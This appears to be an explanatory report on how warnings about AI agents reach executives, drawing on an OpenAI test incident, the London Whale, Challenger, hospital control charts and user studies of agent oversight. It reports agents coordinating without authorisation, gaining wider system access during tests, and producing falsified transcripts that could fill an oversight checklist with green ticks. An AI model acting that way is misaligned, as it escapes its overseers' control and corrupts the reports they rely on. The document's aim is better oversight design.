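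In late September, DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*, a syndicated New York Times story, reported that two employees had emailed top executives months before the incident because they worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The employees said the company added no further security protocols.

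This failure was different because the warning reached executives without an engineer closing it or a manager summarising it away. The employees were also right about the gap, since OpenAI later confirmed that its reasoning monitors had not covered the tests. But they had warned about monitoring in general, not the message board, so their emails do not show that executives knew what the agents were doing.

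OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the newspaper that the company took any security concerns seriously and had internal channels for raising them, though he recognised a need to move faster. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the industry, argues in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (2026) that this is nowhere near enough. He wants the company's management replaced and thinks its board should be liable if it does nothing. Whether or not he is right about the remedy, the emails weaken any explanation based only on what leaders had not heard. If the executives' reply was typical, better escalation in June might have produced the same answer.

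### A rule that stops the run by default

OpenAI has since changed how it handles alerts. Its software should notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the people paged cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company is also working on a way to end tests automatically when nobody answers.

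On 19 July, five hours and 34 minutes passed between the alert and the first steps to stop the tests, and agents gained access to more of OpenAI's systems in the meantime. Under the new rule, the pause should come after about an hour. The rule also makes doubt a sufficient reason to interrupt an expensive test, so an engineer who is unsure no longer needs to make a case for it.

The rule is less certain to have changed the outcome on 27 June. The on-call staff had no doubt about the source of the activity. They would have had to pause if "false positive" means only that the software was mistaken, because the alert was genuine, but if the term also covers activity expected in a test, they could have closed the alert as before. OpenAI is developing a list of behaviours that staff must escalate, which includes unauthorised coordination between agents. A specific item like that would have settled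 whether to escalate, at least for behaviours that someone had thought to list.

Stopping by default also interrupts harmless work. Suppose a company receives 50 severe alerts a month, one of them is real, and staff can clear half of the others in time. They would pause about 25 activities, about 24 of them needlessly. Researchers who lose a day's work each time will complain, and the people on call will feel some pressure to find an innocent explanation before the deadline.

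### Value at risk and the London Whale

In early 2012, JPMorgan Chase had many warnings about trades in its Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's spare deposits. Many of them reached senior people, but the bank still lost more than $6 billion. The office's London traders, one of whom rivals nicknamed the London Whale, had built up enormous positions in credit derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on whether companies can pay their debts.

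The number at the centre of the story was value at risk, or VaR. It is the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only a small, chosen share of days. At the 95 per cent level, this share is one day in 20:

P(daily loss > VaR) = 5%

If a bank's VaR is $100 million, it should expect to lose more than that on 12 or 13 of the roughly 250 trading days in a year. VaR appeals to senior managers because one figure in dollars can cover shares, bonds and currencies together. JPMorgan did much to popularise it. As the story is usually told, its chairman Dennis Weatherstone wanted a single page on the whole bank's risk at 4.15 every afternoon, and VaR grew out of the work to produce it.

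VaR has two weaknesses that matter here. It doesn't indicate how large the losses on the worst days might be, so a portfolio that loses $110 million on a bad day can have the same VaR as one that loses $5 billion. It also depends on a model. If daily gains and losses follow a bell curve centred on zero, then

VaR = 1.645 × σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the daily result. With a σ of $60 million, VaR is about $99 million. If analysts adopt a new model that puts σ at $30 million, VaR falls to about $49 million, although the bank owns exactly what it owned the day before.

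The Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found in 2013 that London trades by JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office had pushed the whole bank over its VaR limit for four days in January 2012. Staff told the most senior managers, including the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, and the bank temporarily raised the limit. At the end of the month, the office switched to a new VaR model, which cut its reported figure by about half and left the traders room to take more risk.

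The office's staff believed that the old model overstated the risk, but the new one relied on error-prone manual data entry and contained formula errors. The bank abandoned the new model in May. JPMorgan had reported an average VaR of $67 million for the office in the first quarter, and the corrected figure was $129 million. A manager following the daily number in late January would have seen the reported risk fall sharply even though the traders had not reduced it.

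VaR was only one of the office's measures. The subcommittee counted more than 330 breaches of the office's risk limits and advisory thresholds between January and April, or about four per trading day. Staff mostly ignored the breaches or ended them by raising the limit. People soon stop noticing an alarm that sounds four times a day, and they may conclude, sometimes correctly, that the limits are wrong. At JPMorgan, though, several different measures pointed the same way, which should have made a fault in any one of them a less convincing explanation.

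*Senate Panel Says JPMorgan Misled Regulators and Investors*, ABI's summary of a Wall Street Journal article, reports that in February 2012 one risk gauge projected that JPMorgan could lose $6.3 billion on the trades. A key risk manager dismissed the result as "garbage". The figure was a worst-case estimate, so its closeness to the eventual loss is partly luck. But even someone who thought it was probably wrong should have investigated a number that large.

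The warnings failed at different points in the two companies. At OpenAI, the people who restarted the tests apparently didn't know something their colleagues knew. At JPMorgan, managers knew about the January breach, and the bank responded by changing the limit and then the measure. Better escalation would have helped OpenAI much more than JPMorgan.

### Measures that become targets

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it for control. His point applies to any measure that affects someone's budget, bonus or freedom to act. VaR was useful to JPMorgan for describing risk, but once it also limited how much the traders could do, they had a strong interest in a lower number.

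A company that runs AI agents could easily repeat this. In a million runs, the monitor described earlier catches 90 of the 100 bad ones and wrongly flags about 1,000 harmless ones, raising about 1,090 flags in total. If executives ask the safety team to reduce that total, the team might make the monitor less sensitive, so that it catches only 60 bad runs and wrongly flags about 300 harmless ones. The number of flags would fall by two-thirds, to about 360, but the number of missed bad runs would rise from ten to 40.

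The team may have acted honestly. One flag in six is now real, up from one in 12, and its reviewers waste less time. A manager could defend the change on those grounds, just as JPMorgan's staff defended their model. But the executives see a falling line and think the agents are behaving better. They would be harder to mislead if a different team chose the monitor's settings and the chart marked the date of every change.

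When managers choose the colour on a status report themselves, they can also make the report look better without changing any measure. They have reasons to choose green. Amber is certain to bring immediate questions and extra meetings, and may cause a delay, whereas green causes trouble only if the problem turns out to be real.

Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that some odd agent behaviour will lead to a serious incident, and that reporting it would prevent one. Reporting it will delay her team by a week. If she keeps quiet and an incident follows, the damage to her and her team will be equivalent to ten weeks' work, so their expected loss is 0.02 × 10, or 0.2 weeks. That is less than the week's delay, so her team is better off if she keeps quiet. But if the same incident would set the company back by 500 weeks' work, the company's expected loss is ten weeks, and it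 would much prefer that she report the behaviour.

If ten teams each have an independent 2 per cent risk of an incident, the chance of at least one incident is about 18 per cent, but the leadership report shows ten green marks. Each team has left out a small doubt without lying about any fact, and a 2 per cent doubt is hard to show in three colours anyway.

Nothing that OpenAI has published shows that the on-call staff reasoned like this on 27 June. They may have misjudged what they saw. But employees who hear that tests must move quickly to meet a release date will learn that their superiors don't want to hear about problems that could delay it, and some will stop reporting them. Harsher penalties for silence are one answer, though they also encourage people to avoid finding out about problems. Making it easier to raise a doubt may work better. If the engineer could report the odd behaviour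 in an hour, without automatically delaying her team, she would have good reason to do so.

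## Do better charts lead to better decisions?

A traffic light that turns red by chance every few months is a poor guide to action, and an obvious remedy is to give executives a better chart. It is hard to find out whether this works, partly because researchers who study displays have measured five quite different outcomes:

- whether readers like the display
- whether they understand it well enough to answer factual questions about it
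- whether they detect real problems without mistaking chance for a problem
- whether they decide well what to do
- whether results improve, for example because fewer patients catch infections

A director can enjoy a dashboard and misread it, or spot a problem and choose the wrong response. People may also dislike a display that would help them. *The use of Control Charts by Laypeople and Hospital Decision-Makers* (Schmidtke, Watson and Vlaev, 2017) describes earlier research in which people found one kind of control chart harder to understand than displays such as bar charts, and mostly did not prefer it. The more numerate people liked it more after researchers explained it. A company that asked its managers which display they liked would probably have dropped the chart before anyone explained it to them.

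Most of the useful evidence comes from hospitals. Hospital directors, like executives at an AI company, are responsible for work they rarely see, and they read about it in charts. But hospitals have counted deaths and infections for decades, while companies are still deciding how to define a violation by an AI agent.

### How a control chart works

Walter Shewhart developed control charts for factories. *Shewhart's Forgotten Lessons* (Mohammed, Cheng and colleagues, 2001) explains the idea behind them with five signatures by the same person. No two are identical, but all are recognisably the same signature. A manager could rank them, or fail those below some standard, but asking what went wrong with the worst one would be pointless, because the same person produced all five in the same way. Statisticians call such differences common-cause variation. If a sixth signature were forged, the difference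 would have a special cause, which an investigation could find.

A control chart plots a measure over time, with a central line at its average and limits on either side, usually three standard deviations away. For a count that follows the Poisson distribution, the standard deviation is the square root of the average. If a company's agents make ten unauthorised data transfers a month, then

limits = 10 ± 3√10 = 10 ± 9.5, or about 0.5 to 19.5

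Any monthly count from one to 19 is within the limits, and staff should not look for a special explanation for it. A count of 20 or more is a signal, and so is zero. A month with no transfers might mean the agents have improved or the log has stopped working.

If nothing has changed, a monthly figure falls outside these limits about 0.35 per cent of the time, or once in 24 years. A dashboard with 20 independent measures would give a false signal roughly every 14 months, compared with about four false reds every month from the 20 traffic lights in the earlier example.

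The price is that wide limits miss real changes. If the true average rises from ten to 15, a given month has only a 12 per cent chance of reaching 20. Analysts therefore also look for patterns within the limits, such as six points in a row on the same side of the centre. The table shows how much it helps to watch for six months in a row above ten:

| True monthly average | Outside the limits in a given month | Outside the limits at least once in six months | Outside the limits, or all six months above ten |
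|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (no change) | 0.35% | 2% | 3% |
| 13 | 4% | 23% | 35% |
| 15 | 12% | 55% | 74% |

A control limit is still a threshold, but it is calculated from the measure's own history instead of a target. The chart can therefore show that a process is stable, but not that it is acceptable. If agents break into another company's systems about ten times every month, the chart will show a stable process. Schmidtke, Watson and Vlaev make the same point about hospitals. When ordinary variation includes unacceptable results, managers have to change the whole process, because investigating the latest bad month is unlikely to turn up anything unusual.

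The formula also assumes that events happen independently. Spiegelhalter (2005), in *Handling over-dispersion of performance indicators*, warns that when a measure varies much more than chance predicts, standard limits can wrongly label many institutions as abnormal. AI agents that fail together would cause this problem. In the earlier example of clustered failures, with none on most days and about 109 on a bad day, every day would fall outside limits of 0.5 and 19.5. An analyst can estimate the extra variation from past data and widen the limits to account for it.

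### What readers do with control charts

Marshall, Mohammed and Rouse (2004), in *A randomised controlled trial of league tables and control charts*, tested the charts on health service board members. Each member saw three displays of 30-day death rates at different providers. Some received league tables, which rank the providers from best to worst. Others received funnel charts, which are control charts that compare organisations at one point in time. A funnel chart's limits are wide for providers with few patients and narrow for those with many, so they form a funnel.

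The board members then said whether they would act on the data and, if so, towards which providers. Schmidtke, Watson and Vlaev give the average number of providers chosen:

| Display | League table | Funnel chart |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Second | 4.5 | 1.0 |
| Third | 1.6 | 0.2 |

Over the three displays, readers of league tables picked out an average of seven providers, and readers of funnel charts fewer than two. This is good evidence that a chart's form affects directors' decisions, because the trial was randomised and the subjects were real board members. It is weaker evidence that funnel charts improved those decisions. Investigating fewer providers is better if the ones left out differed only by chance, but the number would also fall if the chart made directors complacent.

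Schmidtke, Watson and Vlaev tried to separate detection from decision. Their first experiment used 170 students at the University of Warwick. Two-thirds had taken a statistics course, but only 16 per cent had heard of control charts. The students viewed either a funnel chart or a league table of 15 hospitals, showing the share of urgent cancer referrals that each hospital saw within two weeks. Two hospitals had the same percentage, but one had 201 patients and the other had 623.

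The number of patients matters because the limits for a percentage depend on it. If p is the overall share and n is the number of patients, then

limits = p ± 3√(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

Suppose the overall share is 95 per cent. The lower limit is then about 90.4 per cent for the smaller hospital and 92.4 per cent for the larger. If both hospitals had a result of 91 per cent, a league table would put them side by side, even though the result could easily be chance at the smaller hospital and probably isn't at the larger.

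The students also saw a chart of one hospital's emergency waiting times over 12 months, with or without control lines. In a second experiment, hospital staff used charts of this kind to decide whether to investigate. Across the two experiments, people identified unusual results more accurately with control charts, but had limited success applying this to harder questions, such as where to go for treatment or whether to investigate.

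The researchers had expected this. They thought a student choosing a hospital might replace the statistical question with an easier one, such as whether small hospitals feel more comfortable. An executive looking at a control chart of agents' violations could do much the same by asking whether she trusts the team that runs the agents.

### From detection to results

A trial covering 237,704 operations in 29 American community hospitals shows how large the gap between detecting problems and improving results can be. *Early Recognition and Response to Increases in Surgical Site Infections* (Baker, Ilieş and colleagues, 2021) tested control charts for spotting rises in infections after surgery. The researchers grouped common operations into 105 clusters, each at a single hospital, and introduced the charts to different clusters at random times over three years. Clusters that did not yet have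 the charts relied on the hospitals' usual surveillance, which continued everywhere.

The charts raised alarms that led to 104 formal investigations, compared with 25 from the usual methods. These alarms also pointed to real faults. Staff examined 502 infections as a result and found at least two lapses from a list of ten good practices in 90 per cent of them.

Infections did not fall. The rate was 0.87 per 100 operations with the charts and 0.79 without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.94 to 1.30, so the charts are unlikely to have reduced infections by more than about 6 per cent. Baker and colleagues call for more research into how to turn this feedback into better practice.

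A French trial had a better outcome. *Retrospective evaluation of an intervention based on training sessions* (Kudrna, Bird and colleagues, 2022) reports that patients did better in surgical departments that used control charts than in other departments. But the departments with charts also received three days of training, structured meetings and logbooks. The meetings may have mattered more than the charts, since they gave surgeons a regular time to decide what to change.

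Schmidtke, Watson and Vlaev describe an older trial, led by Curran and published in 2008, which compared hospital wards that did or did not receive control charts of their infections. By their account, infections fell further on the wards with charts, but the difference was not significant, perhaps because staff on different wards talked to each other. Schmidtke, Kudrna and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster randomised evaluation of a training intervention*, cite what appears to be the same trial as having found that control charts reduced infections, which overstates the result if the first description is right.

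### What hospital boards receive

This matters only if directors see control charts. In *Considering chance in quality and safety performance measures*, Schmidtke, Poots and colleagues (2017) collected the papers for one board meeting at each of 30 randomly chosen hospital organisations in England. The median set of papers had 148 pages and about 40 charts.

The researchers found 589 charts of quality and safety, of which only 88 (15 per cent) gave any indication of how much the figures might vary by chance. The abstract's figure of 6 per cent is lower because it divides the 88 by all 1,488 charts in the papers, including financial ones that the researchers did not check for this feature. Charts with a target or other external standard were almost twice as common, at 159. Only six of the 72 control charts stated where the limits were, so most readers could not tell how often to expect a false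 alarm.

One hospital's chart of readmissions illustrates what directors were missing. It had a clear peak in December, which might well have led someone to call for an investigation. When Schmidtke and colleagues redrew the chart with control limits, the peak fell within the range of chance, and the low point in May stood out more. The board might have learned more by asking why readmissions were so low in May.

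Schmidtke and colleagues suggest that board members may not know that control charts exist, and that staff may be unsure how to make them or which type to use. They recommend starting with the "XmR" chart, which plots individual values and estimates normal variation from the differences between consecutive points. However, *The I′-chart* warns that software often leads people to use this type whether or not it suits the data, and that a poor choice can produce misleading signals. For a company that has no control charts, the XmR chart still seems a sensible place to start.

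The English health service's Making Data Count programme aimed to increase both the demand for control charts and their supply. Board members attended a session of about 90 minutes that used their own hospital's data, and analysts had longer training. Kudrna and colleagues compared ten participating hospitals with ten similar ones that did not take part. Control charts' share of all charts in board papers rose from 7 to 21 per cent at the trained hospitals and from 0.6 to 1.2 per cent at the others.

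The trained hospitals varied widely around the average. One went from no control charts to 72 per cent, while two had none either before the training or several months after it. The trained hospitals had chosen to take part, so they may have been keener to change than those in the comparison group.

Schmidtke, Kudrna and colleagues later ran a randomised trial of the same programme to deal with this problem. They worked with 15 hospitals that had been slow to adopt control charts, and trained about half of them immediately. The share of control charts rose by about 30 percentage points in the trained hospitals and 29 points in those still waiting. After adjustment for starting points, the trained hospitals were nine points ahead, with a confidence interval from 34 points behind to 52 points ahead. The trial was therefore too small to rule out a large benefit or a large harm.

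The researchers think the hospitals on the waiting list picked up the method from a national campaign or from other hospitals' published papers. This is plausible, because some hospitals on the list had started using a type of icon that the training programme had invented.

The trial counted each icon as a control chart, which complicates the result further. Each icon reduces a control chart to two coloured symbols that show whether the measure has changed and whether it reliably meets its target. If we count only full control charts, their share rose by six percentage points in the trained hospitals and by 24 in the others. At one trained hospital, full control charts fell from 11 of 42 charts to three of 64, although the count including icons rose to 42.

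The icons improve on ordinary traffic lights because they change colour only when the data are unusual. But a director who sees only the icon still can't see the history behind it. The written notes with some charts did not make up for this. Of the 131 notes in the papers, only one explained where the limits were, and about a quarter gave a reason for the variation.

The 33 trainees who filled in feedback forms rated the sessions 4.7 out of five on average, and all of them believed the training would improve their hospital's performance. The two studies of Making Data Count measured what trainees thought and what appeared in board papers, but not whether boards made better decisions or patients benefited.

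### Dashboards and feedback

Research on clinical dashboards comes closer to measuring behaviour, though its subjects are mostly doctors and nurses rather than directors. *Impact of visualising healthcare quality performance*, a systematic review, covers nine studies of dashboards and three of scorecards. All 12 measured what clinicians did, such as which drugs they prescribed or how often they ordered laboratory tests. Ten compared the display with usual care or no display, and two compared it with education. The reviewers judged the risk of bias to be severe in three of the non-randomised studies and low in five.

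A much larger body of research deals with "audit and feedback", which means measuring professionals' work and reporting the results back to them. A dashboard is one way to do this. In the 2012 edition of a review for Cochrane, an organisation that compiles medical evidence, the median improvement was 4.3 percentage points, which would raise the share of patients receiving recommended care from 60 per cent to about 64 per cent. The middle half of the results ran from 0.5 to 16 points, so in a quarter of the comparisons the improvement was 0.5 points or less.

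*Promoting professional behaviour change in healthcare*, an overview of many such reviews, describes the effects as often small but potentially important. They depended on how well people were already doing and how they received the feedback. *Evidence from district level inputs to improve quality of care* reports estimates for childhood immunisation ranging from a fall of 17 percentage points to a rise of 49, although the studies were few and of low quality.

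*Growing Literature, Stagnant Science?* (Ivers, Grimshaw and colleagues, 2014) reviewed the accumulated evidence on audit and feedback and found that the growing number of trials had added disappointingly little insight.

A dashboard will probably help an executive even less than these figures suggest. A doctor who learns that she prescribes too many antibiotics can prescribe fewer the same day, but a chief executive who learns that AI agents are breaking rules more often has to persuade other people to change something, and may not know what needs to change.

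### Intervals that answer different questions

A chart can also affect how confident readers feel about a result. Suppose a company tests two versions of an agent on 400 tasks each. The old version takes 60 minutes on average and the new one takes 55, and the standard deviation is 20 minutes for both. The company could draw either of two intervals around each average:

95% confidence interval = average ± 1.96 × σ ÷ √n

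95% prediction interval = average ± 1.96 × σ × √(1 + 1 ÷ n)

The confidence interval shows how precisely the company knows the average run time. It runs from about 58 to 62 minutes for the old version and from 53 to 57 for the new one. Because the intervals don't overlap, the new version looks clearly faster. The prediction interval shows where a single future run is likely to fall. If run times follow a bell curve, it runs from 21 to 99 minutes for the old version and from 16 to 94 for the new one. On that chart the two versions look almost the same, and a random run of the new version would be faster than a random run of the old one only about 57 per cent of the time.

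Readers often mistake confidence intervals for prediction intervals. Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman studied the consequences in *How visualizing inferential uncertainty can mislead readers about treatment effects in scientific results* (2020). Online participants who saw confidence intervals overestimated the benefit of a treatment and were willing to pay more for it than those who saw prediction intervals.

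Whether executives should see prediction intervals depends on the decision they are making. An executive deciding whether to replace the old version across 10,000 runs needs to know the average, because saving five minutes a run adds up to more than 800 hours, but a manager who has promised a customer one report within the hour needs to know how much single runs vary. A label explaining whether the interval shows uncertainty in the average or variation between single runs would help both of them.

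### Do charts persuade people too easily?

Some researchers have worried that charts persuade people simply by looking scientific. Mic's *Want to Change Someone's Mind?* reports a study by Tal and Wansink in which 67 per cent of participants believed a written claim that a new drug worked, but 97 per cent believed it when the text came with a simple graph making the same claim. If this effect were general, any executive dashboard would make its figures more believable than they should be.

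Dragicevic and Jansen (2018), in *Blinded with Science or Informed by Charts?*, repeated the work in four experiments with 623 people on two crowdsourcing platforms. They suspected that the original charts had simply helped people judge how well the drug worked. To test this, in one experiment they showed some participants a bar chart and gave the others an extra sentence that repeated the same two quantities in numerals.

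The four experiments did not replicate the original finding. The chart clearly contributed more to understanding than to persuasion. Dragicevic and Jansen acknowledge that the persuasive effect may exist under particular conditions. The subjects were online volunteers looking at a trivial chart, so the results don't rule out the possibility that a polished dashboard could impress a board.

### The Challenger dispute

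The most famous claim that a better chart would have changed a decision concerns the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart shortly after its launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets, where rubber seals called O-rings had failed in the cold. The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had recommended against it. NASA officials challenged their evidence, and Thiokol's managers withdrew the recommendation.

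Edward Tufte, a prominent writer on chart design, argued in his book *Visual Explanations* that the Challenger engineers' displays were partly to blame. Online Ethics Center's *Representation and Misrepresentation* summarises his view that they should have used more convincing graphics to show the risk. Tufte drew his own chart, with the temperature of each earlier launch along the bottom and the damage to its O-rings up the side. The coldest earlier launch had been at 53°F (about 12°C). The forecast for Challenger was 26 to 29°F, far to the left of every other point.

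The data do contain a pattern that the engineers' charts did not make plain. Seven of the 24 earlier flights had damaged O-rings. All four flights below 65°F were among the seven, but only three of the 20 warmer ones were. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all have damage is

(7 × 6 × 5 × 4) ÷ (24 × 23 × 22 × 21) ≈ 0.003

or about one in 300. Someone who looked only at the seven damaged flights would miss this, because their temperatures ranged from 53 to 75°F.

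Some of Tufte's admirers claim much more than this evidence supports. AskTog's *Tog on Software Design* says Tufte's chart would have "eliminated all doubt" in each manager's mind and saved the astronauts, which nobody can test. A chart of flights between 53 and 81°F also can't show what happens at 29°F, although it can show how far outside past experience the launch would be.

The philosopher Wade Robison replied to Tufte together with Roger Boisjoly, one of the Thiokol engineers, and two students. They pointed out that the engineers had already made the essential argument, that the forecast temperature was far outside the range of all earlier successful launches. The engineers had also asked for data to explain a massive gas leak past the seals on a January 1985 launch, but had not received it. They had told their managers and NASA that continuing to fly without an explanation could be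 catastrophic. Robison, Boisjoly and their co-authors concluded that the engineers had done what their profession and ethics required.

Boisjoly had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the record supports much of it. In the summer of 1985 he wrote to his managers that they could lose a flight and the launch pad unless a team made the seals its first priority. By January 1986 the managers had heard the warning more than once, so at most, the engineers failed to persuade them.

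The officials who challenged the engineers called the evidence inconclusive, and Tufte may still be right that a clearer chart, covering all 24 flights, would have been harder to dismiss. But the chart would have supported an argument about probability, when the engineers had to prove that the launch was unsafe. Under a rule like OpenAI's new one for alerts, which requires staff to pause when they can't rule out a problem, the engineers' doubts would have been enough to stop the launch.

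## Do clear displays help people supervise AI?

Hospital directors usually see their charts weeks after the events, but someone supervising AI agents may have to notice a problem while it is still growing. Nuclear control room operators have a similar job. They watch a largely automated process on screens, usually nothing is wrong, and reacting late can have serious consequences. Researchers have tested displays on these operators in realistic simulators and, more recently, on people who use AI agents.

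### Displays that show how a process should behave

A conventional control-room screen is a mimic diagram, a drawing of the plant's pipes, pumps and valves with a reading beside each. An ecological interface also shows the physical constraints that connect the readings. Its designers work out which laws the process must obey, such as the conservation of mass and energy, and draw them as shapes so that operators can see when something doesn't fit. For a tank of water, the law is

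change in mass = (inflow − outflow) × time

If 500 kilograms of water flow into a tank every second and 490 flow out, the tank should gain 600 kilograms a minute. If the level is falling instead, the tank is leaking or a sensor is wrong, even if every reading is within its alarm limits. With a mimic diagram, the operator has to pick out three numbers and do the arithmetic. An ecological display might draw the two flows as bars joined by a line, whose slope shows which way the level should be moving. This should help most with faults that nobody foresaw, because conservation of mass applies whatever the cause, whereas an alarm or a written procedure exists only if someone thought of the fault in advance.

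Lau, Jamieson and colleagues (2008), in *Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design*, tested this with six crews of licensed operators in a full-scale simulator of their own type of plant. The ecological displays covered only the turbine side, so the results come from the six turbine operators. Each worked through six scenarios, three with faults that the plant's procedures covered and three with faults that they didn't. The operators used a computerised version of the plant's original wall panels, an improved version with extra graphics and trend lines, and the ecological displays. An expert compared their work with solutions written in advance and gave separate scores for the five to ten minutes before the first alarm and the half-hour or so after it.

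The ecological displays had a marked advantage only before the first alarm in scenarios where no procedure covered the fault (F(2, 9) = 6.08, p = 0.02 for the interaction). After an alarm, or when a procedure applied, operators did about equally well with all three displays. Contrary to the theory behind them, ecological displays did not help operators deal with unforeseen faults after the alarm. The displays did not differ significantly when results were averaged over all scenarios and phases (p = 0.41), so reporting only the average would have hidden the benefit.

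*Evaluation of Ecological Interface Design for Nuclear Process Control* (Burns, Skraaning and colleagues, 2008) examined situation awareness in the same experiment, meaning how well the operators understood what the plant was doing. Similarly, ecological displays improved awareness when operators could not rely on procedures, but not when they could. Both papers describe the same crews, so this isn't independent confirmation. For faults outside the procedures, the performance score for each display comes from only six runs, one per operator.

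AI agents don't obey conservation laws, but a company can set rules that work in a similar way. OpenAI meant each agent in the July tests to work alone, so the expected number of messages between agents was zero. A display that plotted actual messages against that zero would have shown that something was wrong, even if no one had anticipated a message board, as long as the software recorded the messages. The nuclear studies suggest that such a display is worth trying, but they can't show that it would work. The operators in those studies also knew their plant well and had about seven hours of training on the displays, which is more training than most directors will get with a dashboard.

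### When the system is usually right

People check a system less when it is usually right, which researchers call automation complacency. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automation leaves people to step in when something goes wrong, but takes away the routine practice that would have prepared them to do so. Ten years later, Raja Parasuraman and colleagues found in a flight-simulation experiment that people caught far fewer failures of an automatic system when its reliability was constant than when it varied. The effect appeared when people had other tasks to do, as most executives do, but not when watching the system was their only job.

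Checking less is often sensible. Suppose a check takes ten minutes and finds half of all faults, and each fault that slips through costs 20 hours of work. If p is the share of runs with a fault, then

average saving per check = p × 0.5 × 1,200 minutes

For minor faults, a ten-minute check is worthwhile only if more than one run in 60 has a fault, so a person whose agent goes wrong once in 200 runs is right to stop checking. But if a fault wastes 2,000 hours, checking is worthwhile until faults are rarer than one in 6,000 runs. Someone who has seen only minor faults could easily check too little to guard against serious ones.

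People are also likely to overestimate how reliable an agent is, because a fault they miss looks like a success. If an agent gets one task in ten wrong and its user catches 40 per cent of the faults, the agent will seem to fail at only one task in 25.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) measured how many such faults people miss. They asked 36 people with at least basic knowledge of Python to complete six tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it visibly failed the supplied tests, and in two it passed the tests but contained a hidden fault. The researchers had told participants that the tests covered only basic functions.

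Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden faults, or 39 per cent. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at four or five out of five. They were nearly as confident as when they had fixed the fault, so a manager who asked them whether the work was sound would have learned very little.

Laziness doesn't explain most of the misses. In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than run the supplied tests, but in 23 of these the extra checks were generic, such as asking the agent to check its own code. One task was to calculate a running total of a member's charges, and the faulty code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example would probably not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should then be zero. In 35 cases, participants produced evidence that exposed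 the fault, but in five of those they didn't recognise what it meant.

A company that counted its staff's reviews would have rated most of these people as diligent. Typing speed and mouse movements did not distinguish the people who fixed a fault from those who missed it. Those who fixed it took 10.8 minutes on average, compared with 5.8 for those who missed it, although fixing a fault itself takes time. They also spent a larger share of the task without typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Beginners fixed 17 per cent of the hidden faults and advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent. People who often delegated work to AI agents did no better than the rest.

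A visible failure may briefly make people more careful. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came right after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second result comes from only six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat the drop as suggestive.

Feedback may have a more lasting effect. After three tasks, participants learned how well their solutions had worked, and the share of hidden faults they fixed then rose from 28 to 51 per cent. They chose better what to check, though they checked no more often. Practice may account for some of the improvement. Participants' confidence hardly changed, even though they had just learned about their mistakes.

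### Explaining how a model reached its answer

Showing people how an AI model reached its answer seems a reasonable response if they check too little or in the wrong places. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested this in experiments with 3,800 people, published in 2021 as *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple statistical model. The model had either two inputs or eight, and its calculation was either displayed or hidden, but the models were otherwise equivalent.

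People who could see how the two-input model calculated its answer were better at predicting its output, but they did not follow its advice more closely. People who saw a model's workings were also less able to detect and correct its large mistakes than people who did not. The researchers suspected information overload. Today's AI models are far more complicated than a price formula, but the experiments are still useful evidence that showing people how a system works can help them understand it while making them worse at supervising it.

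Experts have similar trouble with visual explanations. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues observed 11 data scientists and surveyed another 197 to study two tools that chart how much each input contributes to a model's predictions. The charts were meant to help them find common problems in models and data, but the data scientists often trusted the tools too much or misused them. Few could accurately describe what the charts showed. A director with no training in data science is unlikely to do better.

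### A clearer record of one agent's work

An agent's record is mostly in plain language, so it is easier to understand than a statistical model's calculation, but it is also much longer. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people checking the work of an agent that used a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. The agent's interface, Magentic-UI, displays its plan, each action and a series of screenshots.

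In the first study, participants asked the agent how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended in a wrong answer. Most often, the agent could not find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. Only half of the affected participants noticed the estimate.

The second study compared three ways of summarising the record: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to the evidence, and a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants recognised 39 per cent of wrong answers with the flowchart, 52 per cent with the text and 65 per cent with the checklist. The tasks also differed between designs, which may explain some of the gap. But several people who accepted a wrong answer said they did so because the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart can show a sensible plan and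 leave out the step the agent carried out badly.

For the third study, the researchers built a new display around the checklist and linked each item to the relevant part of the record. Participants judged four answers with the original display and four with the new one, and half of the answers in each set were wrong. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report that overall accuracy rose from 73 to 77 per cent. Their published percentages and averages also make it possible to work out the number of answers of each kind that people judged correctly:

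| | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when missing a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The new display did not help people catch more errors. Accuracy rose slightly only because participants accepted two more correct answers. They caught errors about 15 per cent faster, but they were also more confident about the errors they missed.

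The display's green ticks may be partly responsible. The display marked each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted, based on the agent's own record. If the record wrongly listed a requirement as met, the reader saw a green tick. The falsified transcripts that METR found in July could produce a whole page of green ticks. A company could reduce this risk by basing the ticks on a separate check instead of the agent's account.

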